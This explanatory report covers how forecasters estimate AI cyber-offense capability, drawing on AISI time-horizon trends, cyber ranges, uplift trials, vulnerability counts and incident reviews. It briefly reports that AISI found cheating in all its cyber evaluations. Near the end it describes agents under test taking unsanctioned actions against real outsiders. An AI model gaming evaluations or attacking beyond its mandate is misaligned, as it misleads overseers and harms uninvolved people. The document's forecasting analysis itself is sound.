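| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 45 minutes | 50 months |
| 5.0 months (top of the leave-one-out range) | 84 minutes | 31 months |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 94 minutes | 29 months |
| 4.1 months (bottom of the leave-one-out range) | 122 minutes | 26 months |

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so models would reach the 20-hour horizon in late 2029 under AISI's first estimate and in early 2028 under its second, made three months later. That revision moved the date by almost two years, whereas leaving out a model moves it by only a few months.

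AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier. A projection for the best models should therefore start from the fitted line rather than from Sonnet 4.5, and this change would make all the projected dates earlier. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite cannot test a 20-hour horizon.

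### The token budget changes the trend

AISI kept the 2.5 million token cap so that it could compare old and new models, and because the newest models succeed too often without it for their horizons to be calculated. It warned that the cap understates what these models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, measures by how much.

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises with the time a person needs for it, roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine whether a good model gets a long horizon. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and increased the horizon of the best models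 from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if a trend with a doubling time of 4.7 months became 60% steeper, its doubling time would fall to 2.9 months.

The trend is steeper because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. As AISI observed, older models tended to lose track of what they had done and fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) found the same pattern on benchmarks in several fields, and concluded that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate the best models' abilities as models improve. In the cyber tests it drew on, the agents learned whether each attempt had succeeded,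 which is often realistic because attackers usually notice when they gain access to a server.

The effect also seems to appear in the Lyptus study. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of its findings, reports that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised the model's 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain may be luck, because rerunning only the failed tasks gave the model a second chance at them without the risk of failing tasks it had already passed.

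Ignoring the token budget can put a forecast off by more than a year. The same models on the same tasks have a time horizon of 2 hours with the small budget and 14 hours with the large one. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the 2-hour horizon would take about 16 months to reach 20 hours, and the 14-hour horizon would take between two and three months. The small budget is fine for comparing this year's models with those of 2024, but the large one is more relevant for estimating what an attacker could do, because tokens are cheap compared with a ransom. AISI put the cost of a run with 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

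Neither horizon is very precise. The 14-hour estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve, because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours. The 2-hour estimate is surprisingly low, given that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within the small budget. It may reflect failures on shorter tasks (AISI notes that models struggle with some things that people do quickly) or the way AISI fits the curve.

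### Completing a 20-hour attack is not a 20-hour horizon

AISI's cyber ranges test longer tasks than the narrow suite does. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Cooling Tower is an attack on an industrial control system, which *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* divides into seven steps. That paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens therefore helped about as much as raising it from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off.

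AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its development, so the results are easy to confuse. Its first report, in April 2026, used the earlier checkpoint, and its May report used a newer, stronger one. The table shows how many attempts each model completed from start to finish.

| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
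|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | Not reported |

The first results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from gentic.news' *GPT-5.5 ties Claude Mythos*, and the later ones from AISI. The row for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). With only ten attempts each, a difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be chance. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger, because no model had completed it before.

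It is tempting to conclude that Mythos Preview had a 20-hour time horizon in May 2026, about two years ahead of the faster projection. But six successes in ten is 60%, and the projection was for 80%. If the odds halve with every doubling of length, as in the invented example, a model that succeeds 60% of the time at 20 hours reaches 80% at only 7.5 hours. (The true success rate could still be 80%, since a model that good would complete six or fewer runs out of ten about 12% of the time.)

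The token budgets also differ. Agents had up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones, and AISI found that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million, so every model would have failed under the 2.5 million cap used for the 4.7-month trend. The Last Ones is also a single task, while a horizon describes how a model does on many tasks of a given length, and a model can be unusually good or bad at any one of them. AISI leaves its ranges out of the horizon estimates because it had only two at the time.

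The newer range, Zero Energy, poses a different problem for forecasters because success on it rose abruptly. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. But it failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra then completed all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November 2026, completed all 12. AISI had spent five months building the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in an X post quoted by Constantin that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

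Success rates of 0%, 100% and 100% are too few and too extreme to extrapolate. Once models always succeed, time and cost are more informative. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecaster could track both measures on the same range for several more generations.

### Putting unlike tests on one scale

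Time horizons need tasks with known human times, which most benchmarks lack. Epoch AI's combined cyber index needs only the scores. Indexes of this kind give every model an ability and every test a difficulty, and choose the numbers that best reproduce all the scores at once. In a common form of the method:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(ability − difficulty))

The number s measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. The tests do not need to resemble one another, and no model needs a score on every test, as long as enough models have scores on more than one.

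Here is an example with s = 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy test, which is odds of 1 to 1. Model B scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the hard test divides the odds by 16. Model C has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. Its odds on the easy test should be 16 to 1, which is a score of about 94%. Model B's two results are enough to compare A with C, even though A and C have no test in common.

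Epoch AI plotted each model's ability against its release date and found a roughly straight line since early 2025. A model's lead in months is its height above this line divided by the line's monthly rise. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so on the old trend a model this good would have appeared around November 2026 instead of April. This estimate is for the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, not the weaker early one. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

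The index supports AISI's finding of a jump but is not independent evidence for it, because AISI's puzzles and ranges are among the fifteen or so tests it includes. Much of the model's lead comes from those ranges, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench, so the 7-month lead mostly reflects its ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI was much less certain how far ahead the model was at finding flaws. The index also leaves out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, because AISI published the number of complete runs but not the average number of steps.

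UK AISI and CAISI use a similar scale, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Their estimate for Kimi K3 has a wider margin of error than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. An index can place a model on its scale from one score, but a single test of exploits provides little evidence of how well the model can carry out the rest of an attack.

### Forecasting when anyone can download the same ability

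The criminals in the dental example could not sign up for Mythos Preview, but they can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. A forecaster can estimate when they will have a given ability by taking the release date of the first closed model that had it and adding the time open-weight models usually take to catch up.

AISI measured the lag by matching each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed like Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of 4 months. On the cyber ranges, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of 7 months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by 6 to 10 months. The narrow tasks had the 2.5 million token cap, but the best matches were the same when AISI raised the cap to 50 million and used its full set of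 96 tasks.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one of similar ability would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone else has the same tools.

If the frontier horizon doubles every D months and open-weight models follow the same curve ℓ months later, their horizon at any moment is the frontier horizon divided by 2^(ℓ/D). With a lag of 4 to 7 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, open-weight models can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long as frontier models can. If the doubling time were 8 months, the same lag would put them at about 55% to 71%. The same lag therefore means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster.

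The method can only measure the lag for abilities that open-weight models have already matched. By July 2026 they had matched Opus 4.6 but not Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether they would repeat the spring's jumps. A test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI that month gave some reason to doubt that they would. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

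By December there was less doubt. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The lag is therefore 4 months to the model's release, or 5 months to the release of its weights. The date of the weights is better for estimating when people can remove the safeguards. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, so the comparison does not show how long open-weight models will take to reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra.

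Price also affects how many people can use an ability once it is available. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. V4-Pro performed worse on the ranges, but a gang could make dozens of attempts with it for the price of one with GLM-5.2.

### When extrapolation fails

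The data series are short. AISI fits each trend to a small number of models, and three months of new data and analysis cut its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. A projection deserves little confidence if it extends much further ahead than its data goes back, and the useful part of AISI's series begins only in late 2024.

Saturated tests make trends harder to project. When a model completes all the longest tasks, the data show only that its time horizon is long, and the specific estimate depends on the fitted curve. In AISI's results, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have large upper error bars for this reason. A forecaster who treats such an estimate as an ordinary data point can easily find a slowdown or an acceleration that isn't there. Cheating can also distort the success rates, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

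Raising the token cap partway through a series of tests can be mistaken for progress in the models. The model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours gained 2.6 doublings, or about a year of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months, although the model itself had not changed. If testers raise the cap, they need to rerun the older models under the new one before fitting a trend line.

A break in the trend is the hardest case to forecast, because a few points above the line are consistent with several futures. In the worked example, the 20-hour horizon was 29 months away at a doubling time of 4.7 months. If Mythos Preview was an isolated jump and later models return to the old line, it is still 29 months away. If the jump permanently moved the trend forward by 7 months and growth continues at the old rate, it is 22 months away. If the doubling time has fallen to 3 months, it is 19 months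 away. The three forecasts differ little at first, so results from one or two new models may not be enough to tell which is right. Until more models have been tested, a forecaster can publish all three dates with a probability for each, and state the success rate and token budget to which they apply.

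## Checking benchmark results against trials with people and real-world data

A benchmark score measures an agent working alone, so it is only a proxy for how much more damage people will do, or prevent, once they have the agent. Researchers can check this proxy with randomised trials, which assign people by chance to work with or without AI, so that a large difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. They can also check it against real-world data, such as how many vulnerabilities companies publish and patch, and how many vulnerabilities attackers exploit.

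### RAND's trial for the UK government

AISI commissioned RAND, a non-profit research institute, to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges formed three complete attack chains. Half of them could use AI chatbots running on models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

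AI made little measurable difference. Most of the differences in completion rates were statistically insignificant, so chance could easily have produced them. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", because AI gave people enough skill or motivation to keep going but did not help equally with every step. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was significant. These ratios cover only people who finished, so they understate the time AI saved if it helped some slower people finish who would otherwise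 have given up.

A trial of this size could easily miss a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group contained 40 novices, and that 30% of them finished without AI and 48% with it. The standard error of the 18-point difference is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 40) = 0.107

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 21 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. The trial would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a true 18-point effect. Raising that chance to the usual 80% would take about 110 novices in each group, and detecting a 5-point effect as reliably would take nearly 1,400 in each. The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain effects.

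Scores on the harder chains were so close to zero that they provided little information about AI's contribution, a problem known as a floor effect. If AI raised a person's chance of finishing from 0.1% to 1%, there would still be a 46% chance that none of 78 people with AI finished. But among 10,000 would-be attackers, the same change would mean about 100 successes instead of 10. The scores on individual questions help a little, since they can show progress by people who never reached the end.

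The model refused a request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore estimates what people gain from a commercial chatbot with its safeguards on. A criminal who has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model would not lose time to refusals.

RAND published the results on 28 May 2026, when the chatbots it had tested were far behind the best models. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon of the best models would have roughly quadrupled since August 2025. In June, some of the same researchers published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under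 an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to get around frozen processes. Participants using the chatbots had generally failed the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them.

The follow-up compared agents with the earlier human results and did not include a new randomised trial, so the agents' effect on novices is an inference, though a fairly safe one for targets like these. If an agent can complete an attack by itself, a novice's uplift is roughly the agent's success rate minus the novice's own rate, which was close to zero on the harder chains. A benchmark score is then a much better proxy for novice uplift than it was in 2025. It is still weak evidence about targets with active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include. Their results are also harder to interpret because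 an agent sometimes saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

### Other comparisons, including defenders

Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, has a much larger data set, but it comes from a competition instead of a randomised trial. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, on 36 challenges over three days. Experienced teams did considerably better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. RAND's estimates show the opposite pattern, but the gap they show between novices and technical participants may be due to chance. The weaker teams that entered the competition with AI may also have differed from those that entered without it.

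Records of how people use AI could help explain such differences. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 chat messages from a live contest and examines how often the person or the assistant decided the next step. It also compares the contestants with four autonomous agent frameworks, each tested with three Claude models.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested whether agents perform as well on a real network as on benchmarks. In *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, its agent ARTEMIS came second overall and beat 90% of the human participants. The company concluded that existing benchmarks understated the real risk, partly because testers had used weak scaffolds. These results imply that only about ten people took part, so one or two different participants could have changed the ranking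 noticeably.

Evidence on defenders is thinner. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled study of 58 people, of whom 34 looked for phishing emails and 24 for intrusions. With AI, the phishing group raised fewer false alarms and the intrusion group missed fewer attacks. Both tasks are forms of attack detection, and the samples were even smaller than RAND's. AISI has also used AI to find configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems. The methods that took more human effort gave more useful results, but this was a case study with no comparison group. None of these studies measures whether AI gets patches installed faster, so they don't fill the gap in the benchmark table for deploying fixes.

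### More vulnerabilities, or more searching

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software. If the model was as good at finding flaws as Anthropic said, the effect should appear in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), which gives each published flaw a number.

It did appear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws, those rated high or critical, that 21 notable organisations such as Microsoft and Mozilla had published. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A later analysis by Epoch AI (2026) put the total at about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, against a record of about 490 in any month before the announcement. (That record was about 440 in an earlier version of the data, because organisations keep revising severity ratings.)

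The table uses monthly figures from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* for all publishers, not only the 21. Together they published an average of 1,634 serious flaws a month in 2025.

| Month in 2026 | Serious flaws published | Above the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2,926 | 79% |
| April | 2,561 | 57% |
| May | 3,247 | 99% |
| July | 5,421 | 232% |
| October | 8,492 | 420% |
| November | 7,995 | 389% |

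The growth in April and May was much smaller than among the 21, some of which had early access to Mythos Preview. The count was higher in March than in April, although Anthropic did not announce the model until 7 April. Epoch AI suggests that use of the model before then may have contributed to the March count. The drop in November is probably not a real decline, because the number of flaws without a severity rating rose by 627 that month, more than the number of serious flaws fell.

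None of this evidence shows how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from spending more money on searching. The May figure for the 21 organisations is 3.62 times the baseline. If they spent twice as much on searching, each dollar found 1.81 times as many flaws. If they spent 3.62 times as much, the model's only effect was to prompt more searching. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so a large rise in spending is plausible. Researchers would have to run old and new models over the same code with the same budget to separate the two effects.

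The closest thing to such a comparison comes from curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl may instead have had so few flaws left that even a far better model would have found almost nothing. The result from one project is not conclusive, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole rise in CVEs to Mythos Preview.

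It is also hard to establish how many flaws Glasswing found. In April VulnCheck, a security company, found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited Anthropic's researchers and one explicitly credited Glasswing. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 9 November VulnCheck had attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. The true contribution is probably larger, since a company that uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its own product need not credit Anthropic. A VulnCheck researcher quoted in the same article believes that AI-assisted searching as a whole accounts for most of the new CVEs.

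Anthropic's own figures for 2 November show how many findings get lost on the way to a patch.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to software maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so the model's accuracy was not the main obstacle. But maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Some of those reports had no outside review and may be false alarms. After five months of Glasswing, VulnCheck praised AI as a tool for finding flaws but complained that Anthropic's published figures were inconsistent.

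### More patches without as many more attacks

In September 2026, Martin reported that patching had run at record rates since June without a comparable rise in cyberattacks. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives figures for Microsoft from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June. It issued 975 in September, of which attackers had already exploited three, and 1,415 in October, of which they had exploited one.

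Estimates of the overall rise in exploited flaws vary widely. Talos found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of known exploited flaws had risen 37%. VulnCheck found no year-on-year growth in exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, its researcher Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a two-thirds rise in the monthly rate. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly turning published flaws into exploits rather than to a surge in zero-days.

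According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck's figure for the share of flaws that attackers exploit was steady at about 1.4% by November. The number of CVEs had more than doubled, so if the 1.4% is a share of all CVEs, the number of exploited flaws had more than doubled too.

These figures cover different months and different lists, so they do not necessarily contradict one another. They also measure the number of flaws rather than the number of victims, so a flaw used against one organisation adds as much to the total as a flaw used against ten thousand.

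### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with some help from AI. The PHP Foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it released patches to everyone on 21 October. Many people, including Whittaker, expected mass break-ins.

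Attackers began trying to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any attempt succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said that, while planning for the release, officials had expected attackers to move much faster.

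A forecaster who judged the attacks' success by the number of attempts would therefore have been badly wrong. On the day of the release, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) warned that the available reports did not show how many attacks had worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but there was no sign of mass exploitation. The following week Sanabria, a security commentator, knew of no actual breaches and found that the public exploits did not seem to work.

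Flaws can cause harm even without a successful attack. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution, so their customers could not use them, whether or not an attacker got in.

In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether October had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The flaws were hard to exploit, although a researcher told CNBC that his team had built an exploit in less than a day. Early patching also protected the largest hosts. The attack counts can't settle the question because nobody can observe how many sites attackers would have broken into if the hosts had waited to patch, and some break-ins may still be undiscovered.

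### Why incident counts mislead

Incident counts include only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautioned that its count of zero-days for 2025 might be incomplete and could change as investigators discovered past incidents.

Delays in discovering break-ins are a particular problem for forecasters because they can hide recent changes in the trend. Suppose investigators discover half of all break-ins immediately and the other half after six months. If the true number doubles from 100 a month to 200, the count for the newest months will still be 100, the same as for older months, because half of the recent break-ins haven't been discovered yet.

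It is often unclear whether attackers used AI, because an exploit rarely comes with a record of who or what wrote it. When Google announced its first case of an attacker using a zero-day exploit linked to AI, it said only that it "believed" AI had helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. Attacks prevented in this way also don't appear in data on harm.

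Most of the organisations that publish the counts have something to sell. Talos's post about the gap between publishing and patching recommends Cisco products to cover it. Anthropic benefits if Glasswing looks successful, and VulnCheck, which disputes some of Anthropic's figures, is a security vendor. These interests can affect what companies choose to count and which comparisons they publish, though they don't make the numbers false. A finding deserves more weight when organisations with different interests agree on it, as Talos and VulnCheck do in finding that published flaws have risen much faster than exploited ones.

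| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | How much a given tool helps given people with a given task | Small effects in small samples, or the effect of models released since |
| Vulnerability counts | How many flaws organisations find and publish | Whether a better model or a larger budget found them |
| Patch counts | How quickly software makers produce fixes | Whether users install them |
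| Exploitation and incident counts | That attackers have used particular flaws, and a minimum for how many | The full number of victims, AI's contribution, or what would have happened without it |

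## Reviewing research papers and incident reports

Counts of patches and exploited flaws rarely show which steps of an attack or defence involve AI, so forecasters review research papers and accounts of real incidents. These reviews are much better at establishing that something has happened than how often it happens, since one credible report of criminals using AI to steal passwords is enough to show that some criminals do it.

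### The procedure

A reviewer begins with a question specific enough to have a recognisable answer, such as "For which attack steps has anybody published evidence that real attackers use AI?" rather than "Does AI help hackers?" They then choose search terms and a date range, and write rules for which papers and reports to include. A coding scheme lists the labels each item can receive, such as the attack step it concerns and whether it describes an experiment or a real attack. Several people apply the rules and labels separately and compare their answers. Finally, they group the evidence by attack step and judge what it shows.

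Keyword searches alone miss many papers. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) started with 48 papers and expanded the pool to 144 candidates by following citations in both directions. Searching for later papers that cite the initial set matters in a fast-moving field, because reference lists lead only to older work.

Potter and colleagues searched for material from 2021 to August 2025. Five researchers cut more than 500 items to 183, giving priority to prominent venues and major laboratories. They then gave each step of attack and defence one of four grades:

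1. No demonstrated effect: they found no sign of AI affecting the step.
2. Research only: they found papers but no reports from the real world.
3. Early real-world use: they found papers and a few early real cases.
4. Large-scale use: people have deployed AI widely for this step.

The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

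Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same number of each label but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent safety, two reviewers made the same decision on 33 of 37 papers, or 89%. If one of them included 24 papers and the other 22, they would agree by chance 53% of the time. Kappa is then (0.892 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.77, which matches the published figure. The review also reports that this check covered only titles and abstracts, and that it revealed that the main reviewer had reversed an earlier decision on three papers.

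Potter and colleagues give no agreement figure in their methods or results, so a reader can't tell whether five other researchers would have chosen the same items or given the same grades. This matters because agreement depends heavily on what people have to judge. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), coders reached a kappa of 0.89 on the shape of a robot. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers used a guide to mark answers to security questions, but reached only 0.41 and 0.42 on two sets of answers. Checking whether a report of real-world use exists should be fairly easy, but deciding whether that use is "early" or "large-scale" is more like marking an answer.

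### The grades in 2025

| Area | Step | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on systems | Reconnaissance | Early real-world use |
| Attacks on systems | Weaponisation | Early real-world use |
| Attacks on systems | Delivery, exploitation and installation | Early real-world use |
| Attacks on systems | Command and control | Early real-world use |
| Attacks on systems | Action on objectives | Large-scale use |
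| Attacks on people | Phishing, voice fraud, deepfakes and similar | Large-scale use |
| Defence | Proactive testing | Early real-world use |
| Defence | Attack detection | Early real-world use |
| Defence | Triage and forensics | Research only |
| Defence | Developing and deploying fixes | No demonstrated effect |

The last step of an attack has a higher grade than the steps before it, even though nobody can steal the dental practice's records without first getting in. This is partly because most incident reports don't describe the individual steps, and Potter and colleagues counted a report towards a step only if it clearly specified what happened there. The lower grades for the middle steps may be due more to vague reports than to a lack of AI.

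Potter and colleagues also used different rules to grade rows that combine several activities. They found AI helping attackers to stay on a machine only in research, and the same was true of most activities under command and control, but they graded each of these attack rows by its most advanced activity. They graded the last defence row by its least advanced activity. Researchers had shown that AI can write patches, and AI had fixed at least one real bug, in the database engine SQLite, but the reviewers found no work on deploying fixes. Under the rule for the attack rows, this row would be at least "research only" and arguably "early real-world use". Correcting it would narrow the gap between attack and defence but not close it.

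A grade also reflects the best published demonstrations, so it can be high where models usually fail. In weaponisation, one paper described AI-written Windows malware, several types of which evaded detection more than 70% of the time, but on the RedCode benchmark, models had trouble producing working malware.

### Coding one incident

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese cyberspies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against around 30 companies and government organisations. Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* notes that only a few of the attacks succeeded. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the attackers automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, and people stepped in only at critical decision points.

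This incident was intentional misuse of a frontier system, so it clearly belongs in the review. But two careful reviewers could categorize it quite differently.

| Question | Cautious coder | Generous coder |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps does it count for? | Those for which an account specifies what AI did | All seven, because AI did most of the work |
| Do failed attacks count? | No, which leaves a few cases | Yes, which makes about 30 |
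| Was the use early or large-scale? | Early, because it was one campaign by one group | Large-scale, because it covered 30 organisations |
| How many sources report it? | One, because the other accounts repeat Anthropic's | Three |

The cautious coder would leave the grade for staying on a machine undetected at "research only", and the generous one could raise it by two levels. The cautious coding is easier to defend because "widely deployed" should mean use by more than one group, and the 80–90% figure doesn't show which steps the AI performed. If reconnaissance takes up most of the effort in an intrusion, an AI system could do 80% of the work and leave the hardest steps to people. Anthropic's full account should let a coder grade more steps than the summaries do.

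The review is about marginal risk, but neither coder can record it on the scale. For example, they cannot record that a spy agency with skilled staff might have broken into the same few organisations without AI, perhaps more slowly.

A case from 2026 does not fit the scale because it was not intentional misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. Some of the agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off some safety filters, but nobody had told them to attack outsiders. A coder would have to leave the case out, even though it is more informative than the spying campaign about what agents do without human direction. A reviewer could record such cases in a separate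 category without changing the grades for misuse.

### What publication leaves out

The people who know most about AI-assisted attacks often have reasons to keep quiet. A ransomware gang gains nothing by describing its tools, and an intelligence agency may hide both its own operations and what it knows about other countries'. Failed attacks are also mostly missing from public reports, because an organisation that blocks an attack rarely learns whether AI was involved. Without them, a reviewer can't calculate a success rate. The spying campaign is unusual because its approximate number of targets is known.

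A lack of publications is therefore weak evidence that nothing is happening. Suppose 20 organisations use AI to deploy patches, and each has a 5% chance of publishing anything about it. The chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so a thorough search could easily find nothing. If each had a 50% chance of publishing, the chance that none did would be about one in a million. Potter and colleagues word their lowest grade as no *demonstrated* effect, but a reader can easily shorten it to "no effect". That would be a serious mistake for deploying fixes, which mostly happens inside organisations that have no reason to write papers.

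Giving priority to prominent venues and major laboratories probably improves the average quality of the evidence. It also biases the selection towards new and positive results, which leading conferences tend to prefer, and towards misuse of the laboratories' own products. Criminal use of privately run open-weight models is less likely to appear, because laboratories can only observe use of models on their own servers.

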